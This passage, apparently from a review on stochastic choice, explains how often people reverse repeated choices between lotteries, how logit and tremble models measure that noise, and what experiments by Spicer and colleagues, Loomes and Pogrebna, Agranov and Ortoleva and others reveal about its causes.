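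Trembles can also make the logit rule fail the additivity test in the previous section. Suppose the true scaled differences are 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. With ω = 0.1, the calculated values are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65, but additivity requires the third to be 3.36. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the lotteries have no fixed utilities.

To estimate ω separately, she can include some pairs with a dominated option, which is worse in at least one respect and better in none. For example, a lottery that pays $2 with probability 1/4 is dominated by one that pays $5 with the same probability. Anyone who reads the question and wants more money will pick the second, so we know the right answer without knowing the person's attitude to risk. People should choose the dominated option in a share ω/2 of presentations, so she can double the observed share to estimate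 ω. If they choose it in 50 of 1,000 presentations, the estimate is 0.1. With only 100 presentations and five such choices, the estimate is the same but its standard error is 0.044, so a handful of these questions is not enough.

Once we know ω, we can correct the other pairs by calculating p from the reversal rate, subtracting ω/2, and dividing by 1 − ω. For the woman with r = 0.32, p is 0.8, and with ω = 0.1 the corrected probability is 0.75/0.9 = 0.833. The corrected odds are 5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so |x| is 1.61 instead of 1.39.

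This correction assumes that she trembles as often on an ordinary pair as on a dominated one, but she may pay less attention to a question that looks trivial, or more to one that looks like a trick. The researcher should also make the better option's advantage large and obvious, because otherwise some choices of the dominated option will come from ordinary logit noise and the estimate of ω will be too high.

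Repeating the dominated pairs shows whether a few people cause most of the trembles. If everyone answers at random 10% of the time, 5% of answers are wrong and 9.5% of repeats reverse. If 10% of people always answer at random and the rest never do, 5% of answers are still wrong, but only 5% of repeats reverse. The formula for Var(p) gives 0 in the first case and 0.0225 in the second. The researcher might remove the careless people in the second case, but removing people would not help in the first, where everyone is equally careless.

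Moffatt and Peters use three standard tests to check whether choice data contain trembles. If there are no trembles, ω is zero, the lowest value it can take. The usual 5% cutoff for a likelihood ratio test then rejects a true hypothesis only 2.5% of the time, so a researcher who uses it is more likely to miss real trembles.

### Estimating people and pairs together

A hierarchical model estimates each person's noise and each pair's difficulty at the same time, along with how much they vary. The data are a list of answers, each labelled with the person, the pair and the presentation. For person i and pair j, the model sets

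p(i, j) = (1 − ω)/(1 + exp(−β(i)D(i, j))) + ω/2

D(i, j) = δ(j) + ε(i, j)

Here δ(j) is the average utility difference for the pair and ε(i, j) is the amount by which this person departs from that average. Most people find a pair difficult if δ(j) is close to zero and easy if it is far from zero. The researcher assumes a distribution for each unknown, such as a normal distribution for the δs, another for the εs and a third for the logarithm of β, which keeps β positive. She can also let ω vary between people if the data include enough dominated pairs.

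The assumed distributions let us work with very few repeats. Someone who never reverses in 20 repeats has an infinite estimate of |x| if we use only her answers. In the hierarchical model she gets a high but finite β, because the other participants' answers show which values are plausible. Her estimate moves closer to the average when she has answered fewer questions.

The model still needs a unit of utility. One convention is to set the standard deviation of the δs to 1. A β of 2 then means 2 per standard deviation of the differences in this set of pairs. A study with more varied pairs would have a larger unit, so the same person would have a larger β. To compare the two studies, the researcher can include some of the same pairs in both and use those to set the scale, provided the two groups of people value them alike on average.

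Comparing people requires the stronger assumption that utility differences have the same spread for everyone. Repeating the questions more times cannot test this. If someone answers very consistently because she cares more than others about every pair, the model still attributes her consistency to β.

Repeats do help the model to separate ε from noise, as the probit version shows most clearly. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the standard deviation of ε across people. The share of people who choose A is then

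P = Φ(δ/√(s² + τ²))

so single answers depend only on the sum of the two variances. When each person answers twice, ε stays the same and the noise is new. For a pair that divides people evenly (δ = 0), the correlation between the two perceived utility differences is

ρ = τ²/(s² + τ²) = cos(πr)

If 20% of repeats reverse, ρ is 0.81 and the variance in taste is 4.2 times the variance in noise. If 40% reverse, ρ is 0.31 and the variance in taste is less than half the variance in noise.

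To fit such a model, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's answers, averages the product over the tastes and noise levels that person might have, and then multiplies these averages across people. Moffatt recommends maximum simulated likelihood, which approximates the average with random draws. Multiplying one person's probabilities relies on extending the independence assumption to her answers about different pairs.

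Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested part of this assumption on 204 people who each made 100 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Twelve pairs appeared twice, fifty choices apart. One presentation of each came just after a pair in which most people would take the riskier lottery, and the other came just after a pair in which most would take the safer one. Wilcox then compared how often people chose the riskier lottery after a risky choice and after a safe one. His measure, which is zero when the preceding choice has no effect, averaged 0.0069 with a standard error of 0.0084. This is good support for the usual practice in experiments of this kind, but he tested only the effect of the immediately preceding choice. He assumed that people carried no memory from the first presentation of a pair to the second, which is the assumption that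 matters most for reversal rates.

Economists often replace the free departures ε(i, j) with a formula for utility. In the simplest model that Moffatt describes, a prize of z dollars has utility zᵃ, and only the exponent a varies between people. Each person's answers to different pairs all help to estimate the same a, so the researcher can estimate β without any repeats. However, she counts as noise every stable preference that the formula cannot express. Tversky's student whose choices formed a cycle would look almost random in this model, even though his answers to any one pair matched in at least 60% of cases, compared with an expected 50% for a coin flip.

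*Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008) compares five noise models in combination with theories of risky choice, and suggests that the choice of noise model may matter more for prediction than the choice of theory. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) points out that typical models give the noise the same variance in every pair, and proposes a theory in which the variance depends on the context. People might, for example, be less sensitive to a one-dollar difference between lotteries worth hundreds of dollars than between lotteries worth five dollars. A model with one β per person would then predict too many reversals for some pairs and too few for others.

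A researcher can check for both problems by fitting the model without the repeats and then comparing its predictions with them. If the model predicts that 30% of repeats will reverse and only 15% do, much of its estimated noise is probably stable taste.

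## How often people reverse their choices between lotteries

When people choose between the same two lotteries a second time, they change their answer roughly 10% to 25% of the time. The rate depends on the lotteries, the interval between the two choices and how much practice people have had.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, note that for over 70 years researchers have observed people reversing their choices when offered the same lotteries again. They cite experiments by Camerer (1989), Starmer and Sugden (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) and Loomes and Sugden (1998), among others. But experimenters have rarely repeated a question more than once. A single repeat gives a reversal rate, but we have to compare early repeats with later ones to see whether people become more consistent.

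The table covers four experiments that presented each pair of lotteries at least four times. Spicer and colleagues ran the first two and published the self-consistency. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2015) reports the other two. Participants saw one pair of lotteries eight times, and the paper gives the number of people who chose each lottery each possible number of times, so we can calculate the reversal rate. Each person's eight answers form 28 pairs of answers. Across the 101 people in their first experiment, the two answers differed in 252 of 2,828 pairs, or 8.9%.

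| Experiment | People analysed | Pairs | Presentations of each pair | Spacing | Payment | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spicer and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 155 | 47 | 4 | One session, once in each round of 50 choices | £4 plus the outcome of one choice | 19.3% |
| Spicer and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 28 | 72 | 12 | Three days within a week, once in each round of 75 choices | £15 plus 1.5% of the outcome of one choice | 24.0% |
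| Loomes and Pogrebna, Experiment 1 | 101 | 1 | 8 | Online, scattered among 180 paid questions | The outcome of one choice, for people drawn at random | 8.9% |
| Loomes and Pogrebna, Experiment 2 | 184 | 1 | 8 | Scattered among similar choices and 20 pricing tasks | Same as in Experiment 1 | 8.5% |

The rates in the last two rows are low partly because most people had a clear favourite. In the first of these experiments, one lottery paid £15 with probability 0.7 and the other paid £40 with probability 0.3. People chose the safer one in 83% of presentations, even though the riskier one paid £1.50 more on average.

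These low rates are also averages over two different groups. In the first experiment, 78 of the 101 people gave the same answer on all eight occasions, and in the second, 144 of the 184 did. Everyone else had an average reversal rate of 39% in both experiments, and hardly anyone had a rate near 9%. The people who never switched may still have been noisy, since someone who picks her usual lottery 95% of the time has a 66% chance of giving the same answer eight times. In the first experiment, two people picked at random would have disagreed in 28% of cases, about three times the rate at which people reversed their own choices.

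All four experiments paid people for only one randomly chosen answer, which gives them little reason to take care over each choice. In Experiment 1 of Spicer and colleagues, each person made 200 choices. If picking the worse lottery costs 50 pence on average when that choice is the one paid, the expected cost of one slip is a quarter of a penny. Loomes and Pogrebna acknowledge that repeating questions weakens the incentive for each one. None of these experiments varied the payment, so we can't tell from them how many reversals higher stakes would prevent.

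### Hey's five rounds

Noise makes it hard to tell whether expected utility theory or one of its rivals describes people's choices best. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) tested whether the noise would fade with experience and make the best theory clear. He asked people the same set of questions in five rounds, in a new random order each time. Each lottery had three possible prizes, with probabilities in multiples of 1/8 that he displayed as segments of a circle.

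Spicer and colleagues report that Hey's participants gave the same answer in adjacent rounds 89.8% of the time, a reversal rate of 10.2%. Self-consistency generally rose from round to round, but people differed a great deal. The noise faded for some people but stayed high for others, and Hey still found it difficult to identify the underlying preferences of this second group. Researchers therefore can't simply discard the early rounds and treat the later ones as free of noise.

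### Repeating the questions in the same order

Spicer and colleagues suspected that some reversals in earlier experiments came from the order of the questions. If the order is random, the same pair of lotteries follows different questions each time, and people may judge an amount by what they have just seen. A prize of £50 might look large after several prizes of £10 to £20 but small after several above £100. A person with no internal noise could therefore reverse her choice, and repeating the questions in the same order would prevent such reversals.

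In Experiment 1, the experimenters recruited 166 people through the University of Warwick and adapted 50 pairs of lotteries from Hey's set. The possible outcomes were a loss of £1 and gains of £1, £3 and £5. Everyone answered all 50 questions in each of four rounds, with one order in rounds one and three and another in rounds two and four. The experimenters gave no feedback on outcomes, because a win or a loss could change later choices.

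Three of the pairs contained a dominated lottery, and each pair was shown four times. Spicer and colleagues dropped the 11 people who chose the better lottery in fewer than 10 of those 12 presentations, then left the three pairs out of the main analysis. Four presentations of a pair allow six comparisons between rounds. Across all six, the remaining 155 people gave matching answers 80.7% of the time.

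This is about nine percentage points below Hey's figure, although the lotteries were similar. Only a small part of the gap comes from which rounds were compared. Hey compared only adjacent rounds, while Spicer and colleagues also compared rounds two and three apart, but they estimated the effect of distance, and by that estimate counting only adjacent rounds would raise 80.7% to about 82%. Hey also used a larger set of lotteries, showed probabilities as pictures instead of fractions, and tested different people.

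In Experiment 1, rounds with the same order were always two rounds apart, so the extra distance could have hidden a benefit from matching the order. In Experiment 2, Spicer and colleagues varied the sequence of the two orders, X and Y. A person might answer in the sequence XYXY on one day, XXYY on another and XYYX on a third. They recruited 29 people, dropped one for choosing too many dominated lotteries, and gave the rest 75 pairs in each of 12 rounds. The pairs came from a collection by Glöckner and Pachur (2012) and had more varied prizes and probabilities than Hey's. Removing two pairs with a dominated lottery and one with a misprinted probability left 72 pairs, each with 66 comparisons between rounds. Self-consistency was 76.0%, close to the 79% that Glöckner and Pachur had found with a single repeat of some of the same pairs.

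Matching the order made no detectable difference in either experiment. In the second, it raised the odds of a matching answer by an estimated 0.5%, and the margin of error makes an effect larger than about one percentage point unlikely. Spicer and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favours no effect by about 200 to 1. The narrow margin of error is better evidence, because the Bayes factor slightly overstates the case for no effect. They treated very large effects as plausible in advance, which counts against any small one.

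This agrees with Wilcox, who found that the preceding choice had no detectable influence on the next one. Experimenters can therefore use random orders without worrying much that the order itself causes reversals. But Spicer and colleagues tested only the order of the questions. People might still judge a prize against all the prizes in the experiment, which were the same in every round.

### Difficulty, distance and practice

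In Experiment 1, people reversed less often when the two lotteries' expected values (average payouts) were further apart. Each extra pound of difference multiplied the odds of a matching answer by about 1.2. The logit rule predicts this as long as people care about the average payout.

The evidence from Experiment 2 is weaker. A conventional test found an effect of the difference in expected value (p = 0.019), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. The conventional test probably overstates the evidence for an effect, because it treated the 66 comparisons for each person and pair as separate observations, even though the difference in expected value is fixed for each pair and there are only 72 pairs. Expected value is also a poor substitute for D when people dislike risk, because two lotteries with the same average payout can differ greatly in value to a cautious person,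 especially in a set as varied as this one.

The effect of difficulty is clearer when the experimenter improves one offer step by step. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a participant in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment who could accept or refuse a gamble that lost 5 cents with probability 1/3 and otherwise won a prize. He always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, his acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%. His reversal rate was therefore zero for the smallest and largest prizes. One acceptance in 14 presentations gives a reversal rate of 14%, and an even split would give 54%.

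Reversals also became more common as more rounds separated the repeats. Each additional round lowered self-consistency by about 3 percentage points in Experiment 1 and by 0.7 points in Experiment 2. If p stayed constant and the answers were independent, the number of rounds between repeats would have no effect, so at least one of these assumptions is false here. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people's decision rules drift over time. Remembering recent answers could produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations requires a different design. Repeats on different days matched about as often as repeats within a day, after accounting for the number of rounds between them.

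Because the distance between presentations matters, we can't directly compare average rates from experiments with different numbers of rounds. Two presentations of a pair are 1.7 rounds apart on average with 4 rounds, and 4.3 apart with 12. Spicer and colleagues think this explains why self-consistency was lower in Experiment 2. But by that experiment's estimate of the effect, the extra distance accounts for less than two percentage points of the nearly five-point difference. The different lotteries may account for much of the rest.

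People reversed their choices less often with practice. Self-consistency between adjacent rounds rose by an estimated 3 or 4 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 5 points in Experiment 2 from the first pair of rounds to the last. Most of the improvement in Experiment 1 came at the start, and excluding the comparison between the first two rounds left no clear trend. People may have needed one round to learn what kinds of lotteries to expect. In Experiment 2, self-consistency kept rising after the start, though not in every round.

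### Practice made people more cautious

Spicer and colleagues found no sign that people became more consistent because they got better at finding the lottery with the higher expected value. In Experiment 1, people chose that lottery less often as the rounds went on, and 88% of participants showed this decline. In Experiment 2, there was no clear change.

They then tested which of several simple rules people followed more often with practice. In Experiment 1, people increasingly chose the lottery that was less likely to pay its lowest prize. The share of choices that followed this rule rose by about 2 percentage points per round. In Experiment 2, where the two lotteries in a pair usually had different lowest prizes, people increasingly chose the one with the better lowest prize. People can use either rule to avoid bad outcomes without weighing all the prizes by their probabilities. They also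 chose faster in later rounds.

A person who always follows such a rule has a self-consistency of 100%, even if the lottery she rejects pays far more on average. A low reversal rate therefore shows that she applies the same rule each time, but not that the rule serves her well. Spicer and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each person's choices, because expected value isn't the right standard for someone who dislikes risk. The utility function described the choices better than any of the simple rules, but the researchers found no clear evidence that people followed it more closely with practice.

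Fatigue might also make people more consistent, because tired people might switch to a simple rule that takes less thought. In Experiment 2, participants chose the better lottery in the dominated pairs less often as the experiment went on. This fits the fatigue explanation, although the simple rules should have led them to the better lottery in those pairs too. Spicer and colleagues point out that an experimenter would need a group that makes just as many choices without any repeats to separate fatigue from practice.

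Wilcox notes a similar shift towards safer choices in other experiments, by Hey and Orme, Ballinger and Wilcox, and Loomes and Sugden. He found no such shift in his own experiment, where subjects saw each pair only twice. The share of risky choices differed by less than half a percentage point between the two presentations.

If p drifts between rounds, some of the changed answers reflect that drift rather than noise. Suppose p, the probability that a person picks the safer lottery, is 0.6 in an early round and 0.9 in a late one. Her expected reversal rate between those rounds is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Two independent answers to the same question would differ with probability 0.48 within the early round and 0.18 within the late one, so the rate between rounds does not measure the noise in either.

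### Learning to follow a ranking

Dohmen and Gerasimou used a different standard and reached a more favourable conclusion about practice. They asked whether all of a person's choices in one round could come from a single strict ranking of the lotteries. Someone who picks lottery A over B, but picks B when a third lottery is added to the menu, fails the test. The share of people who passed rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the fifth.

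The test compares answers to different menus, and each menu appears only once per round, so these are not self-consistency rates. But noise makes people fail the test, so the improvement suggests that noise declined. Average decision time fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds.

Their design makes it unlikely that the order of the questions caused the improvement. Everyone saw the 15 menus in the same order in the first and last rounds, with 45 questions in an individual random order in between. Nine of the menus contained two lotteries, four contained three and two contained four. Participants received a fixed payment plus the outcome of one choice. Because someone who can't decide might otherwise pick at random, they could also postpone any decision, at a cost of 50 pence or 50 cents if that question was later drawn for payment. People rarely postponed, and did so about as often at the end as at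 the beginning.

The people who learned to follow a ranking scored higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who never did. Like Hey's results, this suggests that practice helps some people much more than others.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's results are consistent with the findings of Spicer and colleagues, because a cautious rule can also produce a perfect ranking. The chance of winning nothing ranged from 10% to 62.5% across the seven lotteries in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. Always choosing the lottery least likely to pay nothing settles 13 of the 15 menus, and a person who does this fits a strict ranking however she decides the other two. She would count as maximizing utility without having considered any prize above zero. Dohmen and Gerasimou didn't test whether their participants learned this rule. But of the 53 people whose choices fitted expected utility theory throughout,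 52 were averse to risk, as they would be if they followed the rule.

### Allowing for indifference

To allow for indifference, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined each person's five answers to a menu into a set. They read {A, B}, the set for someone who picked A three times and B twice, as a tie, and {A}, the set for someone who picked A all five times, as a preference for A. They then checked whether a single ranking that allows ties could explain all 15 sets.

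This test is strict because a tie has to hold in every menu. If a person is indifferent between A and B when they appear alone, but always chooses A when both appear alongside a third lottery, at least one of her answers must be a mistake. Without ties, 34 of the 308 people fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions. Allowing ties raised that number to 80.

The method can misclassify people in both directions. A person who prefers A but presses the wrong key once in five presentations appears to have a tie. An indifferent person may appear to have a preference, because five choices won't always reveal a tie. If she chooses at random between two lotteries, she has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same one every time. With three lotteries, she has a 38% chance of never picking at least one of them, which then looks worse than the others. The share of people who behave as though they had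 a stable ranking with ties may therefore be larger or smaller than 26%.

Choice frequencies alone can't always distinguish indifference from noise. Of the 80 people whose choices fitted a ranking with ties, 65 also met the conditions Dohmen and Gerasimou used to test for random utility, in which a person's ranking varies from one occasion to the next. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by decision time, on the theory that people with clear preferences decide faster. By this measure, 25 of the 65 looked more like people with varying rankings, but the split is a rough guess because the cutoff came from the decision times of 15 people. Some people may also change their answers on purpose. Experimenters investigate this by repeating a question several times in a row or by offering a coin flip as a third option.

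### Estimating a probability instead of a preference

Loomes and Pogrebna used repeated choices to estimate how often a person would choose each option, rather than trying to decide which of her answers was the real one. They defined her value for a lottery as the sure amount at which she would choose the lottery half the time. Mosteller and Nogee had used the same approach to measure utility.

In their first experiment, they offered each lottery against nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times each. Suppose a person takes the lottery every time against £7 or less and never against £8 or more. She has taken it in 16 of 36 choices, and her value lies about halfway between, at £7.50. Another person might waver at every amount from £6 to £10 but also take the lottery 16 times. Loomes and Pogrebna give her the same value, using the formula

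value = £3.50 + £0.25 × (number of times she takes the lottery)

The two people differ only in how gradually they switch from the lottery to the sure amount, which depends on β. Loomes and Pogrebna didn't estimate β because they wanted results that did not depend on a particular choice rule. Four presentations per amount are also too few to trace one person's curve accurately.

They estimated probabilities because single answers can make noise look like a systematic contradiction. Imagine 100 people who value a safe lottery and a risky lottery at the same sure amount and choose between the two at random. Their choices vary more when the risky lottery is involved. When the experimenter offers a somewhat larger sure amount, each person chooses the risky lottery over it with probability 0.27 and the safe lottery with probability 0.07.

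A person may choose the risky lottery over the money, the money over the safe lottery, and the safe lottery over the risky one. The probability of this cycle is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. A researcher who saw each choice only once could easily conclude that people have cyclical preferences, even though everyone values the two lotteries equally.

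Most of the contradictions disappeared with repeated choices. Loomes and Pogrebna compared the lottery each person chose more often in eight direct choices with the one that had the higher estimated value for that person. The two differed for 10 of 101 people in the first experiment and 13 of 184 in the second. When they asked the people in the second experiment to state a value directly, 118 of the 184 contradicted their own choices. All but one of the 118 chose the safer lottery but put a higher value on the riskier one, which is the pattern Lichtenstein and Slovic found between choices and bids. Noise in the choices can't explain this, because 102 of the 118 chose the safer lottery all eight times.

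People's choices can also stay the same when their stated values vary considerably. Each person in the second experiment valued each lottery four times, and only 16 of the 184 gave the same value all four times for each lottery. The median person's four values for the riskier lottery had a standard deviation of £2.89. Yet 144 of the 184 never changed their choice between the two lotteries. Stating a value is a different task and may be noisier than choosing, but a choice changes only when the variation is large enough to put the other option ahead, so someone with a strong preference can have very noisy valuations and a reversal rate of zero.

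### Two rates as scaled differences

We can convert the two rates from Spicer and colleagues into scaled differences if we treat each average as though it came from one person and one pair. In Experiment 1, r = 0.193 gives |x| = 2.11, or odds of 8.2 to 1 in favour of the usual choice. In Experiment 2, r = 0.24 gives |x| = 1.82, or odds of 6.2 to 1.

The same β would produce both figures if the typical utility difference was 14% smaller in the second set of pairs. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the participants in Experiment 2 were noisier, and neither figure is an estimate of β.

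The odds may not describe any individual participant. The 8.9% reversal rate in Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment converts to odds of 20 to 1, but most participants never changed their answer, and the reversal rate among the rest converts to odds of less than 3 to 1.

Trembles affect the result only slightly. Loomes and Pogrebna put the usual share of dominated choices at 1% to 2%, so people answer at random in about 2% to 4% of presentations. With ω = 0.03, the corrected |x| for Experiment 1 rises from 2.11 to 2.24. At this rate, trembles would reverse an obvious choice in only about 3% of repeats, so they can't account for most of the 19% that Spicer and colleagues observed.

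The conversion also gives a choice probability of 0.89 for Experiment 1, but this doesn't mean that people chose correctly 89% of the time.

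## What causes a reversal, and which errors leave none

The woman with the two lotteries might change her answer because she misjudges their value a little differently each time. She may instead have a settled preference and sometimes fail to report it. Her taste for risk may vary from one occasion to the next, or she may split her answers on purpose. We can't tell from the reversal rate alone which of these happened, but the explanations make different predictions about dominated options, near-ties and back-to-back repeats. Only the first, noisy valuation, fits a logit model with a single β.

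| Cause of the reversal | Dominated option | Near-tie | Repeats in a row | Does one β describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy valuation | As many reversals as any pair with the same utility difference | Most reversals, up to 50% | Reversals if she values the options afresh | Yes |
| Fixed error rate per question | Reversals at that question's error rate | No necessary link to the utility difference | Reversals if her errors are independent | No, each question needs its own value |
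| Changing tastes | No reversals | Reversals if her possible tastes disagree | No reversals if a taste outlasts the repeats | Not in general |
| Deliberate randomization | No reversals | Reversals if each option is better in a different way | Reversals | No |

### Noisy valuation

Psychologists often model noisy valuation as a build-up of evidence. In the drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use to represent this explanation, the woman receives a weak and noisy signal at each moment in favour of A or B. Her running total X changes according to

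X(t) = X(t − 1) + αD + ε(t)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1 and ε(t) is normally distributed noise with variance 1. She picks A once X rises above a threshold b, and B once it falls below −b. When D is small, the noise can easily carry X to the wrong threshold, and she also takes longer to decide. If the signals arrive continuously, the probability of picking A is 1/(1 + exp(−2αbD)). This is the logit rule with β = 2αb, so a person who waits for twice as much evidence has twice the β.

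In this model, the chance of a reversal depends only on the size of D, the difference in utility between the two lotteries. If one lottery pays slightly more than the other whatever happens, the pair should produce as many reversals as a difficult choice with the same utility difference. Reversals are harder to predict when the same question is asked twice in a row, because the person might weigh the lotteries again or just repeat her first answer.

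### A fixed error rate for each question

In the true-and-error model, each person has a true preference and sometimes gives the other answer by mistake. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, lists misreading the problem, forgetting the decision and pressing the wrong button as possible causes. If a mistake has probability e on each presentation, and mistakes are independent, then

r = 2e(1 − e)

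This is the earlier formula r = 2p(1 − p), with e as the smaller of the two choice probabilities. The logit rule determines e from the utility difference, whereas the true-and-error model gives each question its own e. We can convert each e into a scaled utility difference, but there is no reason to expect the same β across questions.

Birnbaum gives an example in which 100 people answer a question twice. A is the choice of 65 people both times and B the choice of 15 both times, while 20 people switch. The switches give e = 0.113. Since 75% of all answers favour A, the share π of people who truly prefer A must satisfy

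0.75 = π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e

so π is 0.82. We can also reject the idea that everyone prefers A and the B answers are all mistakes. In that case e would be 0.25, about 37 people would switch and only about 6 would pick B twice.

The model also predicts that switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A, which researchers can check. But the estimate of π depends on assuming that both groups make mistakes equally often. If they don't, any π from about 0.65 to 0.85 fits the example perfectly.

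Birnbaum warns that a "true" preference is only whatever systematically drives a person's answers in a given experiment. It can be a bad rule that the person would abandon if someone pointed out the problem.

### Tastes that change between occasions

Suppose the woman is cautious on half of all occasions, when she strongly prefers the safer lottery, and adventurous on the other half, when she strongly prefers the riskier one. Her reversal rate across distant occasions is 50%, although she is never close to indifferent. Under a logit model, the same rate would imply that she is indifferent between the two lotteries.

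Agranov and Ortoleva represent this explanation with the random expected utility model, in which a person draws a utility function at random and picks the option it ranks highest. Every such function assigns more utility to more money, so the person never picks a dominated lottery. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a drawn utility function lasts through repeats in a row, since mood and information are unlikely to change within seconds. Reversals should then occur only between distant repeats.

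The term "random utility" can be confusing here, because economists also use it for models that add fresh noise to the value of each option. The logit rule is one of these, so it belongs with noisy valuation. Some models combine changing tastes with errors. In *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023), for example, a person's true preferences drift over time and she also makes random mistakes in reporting them.

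### Changing the answer on purpose

Most of these experiments pay for one randomly chosen answer. If the woman picks A twice and B once, and one of those answers determines her payment, she has in effect chosen a lottery that gives her A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Under expected utility theory, she gains nothing by mixing her answers, because the value of the mixture lies between the values of A and B.

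She may gain from mixing if she is unsure how to value the lotteries. Suppose A is worth $10 and B $6 by one valuation, and the reverse by another. If she judges each option by its lower valuation, A and B are both worth $6. An even mixture is worth close to $8 by either valuation, so she prefers it. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this kind, called cautious stochastic choice. It predicts that people will mix two lotteries that are attractive in different ways, but will never mix in a dominated one, because that would lower the mixture's value by every valuation.

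A logit β doesn't describe this behaviour, because the answers aren't independent and needn't contain any noise.

### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tried to separate these explanations with an experiment on 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the first part, the students answered ten questions four times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Three of the four presentations offered only the two lotteries. The other also let students pay one token, worth 5 cents, to have a simulated coin decide. In a later part, the students answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repeats in advance.

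Each lottery listed four equally likely payments. In three questions one lottery dominated the other, for example 103 tokens for certain against 98 for certain. In three "easy" questions one lottery was clearly better without dominating, for example 100 tokens for certain against a 75% chance of 20 tokens and a 25% chance of 101. In the four "hard" questions neither lottery was obviously better. One offered an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

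Across the three distant presentations without a coin, 90% of students changed at least one answer, compared with 71% across the three in a row. These figures are much higher than the rate for a single question because they count a change on any question. On each hard question, 39% to 51% of students changed their answer between distant repeats, and 33% to 48% between repeats in a row. Dividing the averages by 1.5, as before, gives reversal rates of 31% for distant repeats and 27% for repeats in a row. On each of the other questions, at most 6% of students changed their answer in either part.

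The reversal rates are similar in the two parts, but students differed more from one another in the later part, when they knew about the repeats and saw them in a row. If everyone had been equally likely to change on each hard question, and changes on different questions had been unrelated, we would expect 91% of students to change at least once in the first part and 88% in the later one. In fact, 90% and 70% did. In the later part, some students split their answers on several questions, while nearly a third never did so on a hard question.

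Response times suggest that the students did not weigh the lotteries again. The median student spent 7 seconds on the first of three consecutive hard questions and 2 seconds on each of the next two, about as long as it took to repeat an answer to a dominated question.

At the end, the students explained in their own words why they had given different answers to the same question when it was repeated in a row. Two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the explanations, and they agreed on the category for 52 of the students who had changed an answer this way. Of these, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify, while six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. These explanations are useful but fairly weak evidence, since people can invent a reason afterwards. In the first part, 29% of all the students paid for the coin at least once.

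Similar behaviour appeared in three short experiments in which participants answered the same question three times in a row. Half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answer to the hard question above, at ten times the stakes. In the other two experiments, 34% of 47 students changed their answer when choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42% of 57 did when choosing how to divide money among three people.

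Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization is the main cause of reversals in their data. In their classification, 61% of students changed answers both when repeats of a question were far apart and when they came in a row, but never when one option dominated the other. Another 23% changed answers only when the repeats were far apart, as noisy valuation and changing tastes would predict, and 6% never changed.

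This classification assumes, as Agranov and Ortoleva say, that people neither draw new tastes nor gather new evidence between consecutive repeats. A model in which fresh noise affects every answer, even to a question the person has just seen, would also fit the 61%, and they acknowledge that under such interpretations "our tests would not be decisive".

### Were the hard questions simply near-ties?

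In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that people sometimes randomize on purpose when an experimenter makes that option obvious. They attribute ordinary reversals between widely spaced repeats of a comparison to strength of preference, not to deliberate randomizing.

They begin with the original data, in which Agranov and Ortoleva had found that utility differences explained little once they controlled for whether a question was hard. But the two options' average payouts differ by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by 15 to about 60 in the easy pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva had also designed the two types from a pilot study, in which people split almost evenly on hard questions and took a long time over them. Near-ties produce the same pattern. The label "hard" therefore contains most of the information about utility differences, and a regression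 that includes both can't show that the differences are unimportant.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question what the response times show. People may answer a repeated question faster because they no longer need to read it, even if they still judge the lotteries again. The objection is fair, although 2 seconds leaves little time to judge the lotteries again.

They then ran three new experiments, which they describe as preregistered. In the first, 103 students in Zurich chose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, seeing each pair four times in random order. Seven of the pairs came from Agranov and Ortoleva, and the other 30 were new and of intermediate difficulty. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from answers to 20 further questions. Students changed their answer at least once on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. Changes became steadily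 rarer as the estimated utility difference between the two lotteries grew.

The second part of this experiment tested whether students had been mixing their answers on purpose. For each pair of lotteries, A and B, students chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries. An urn with three balls for A and one for B gives A with probability 3/4, which is the mixture a student produces by picking A in three of four repeats. Students chose a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases. The urn matched their earlier answers exactly in 144 of those cases, or 15%.

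Students who choose at random will often miss an exact match by chance. A student who wants an even mixture and tosses a mental coin at every repeat will pick each lottery exactly twice only 38% of the time. Applying the same reasoning to all the mixtures that students chose, we would expect about 40% to match, far more than the 15% observed.

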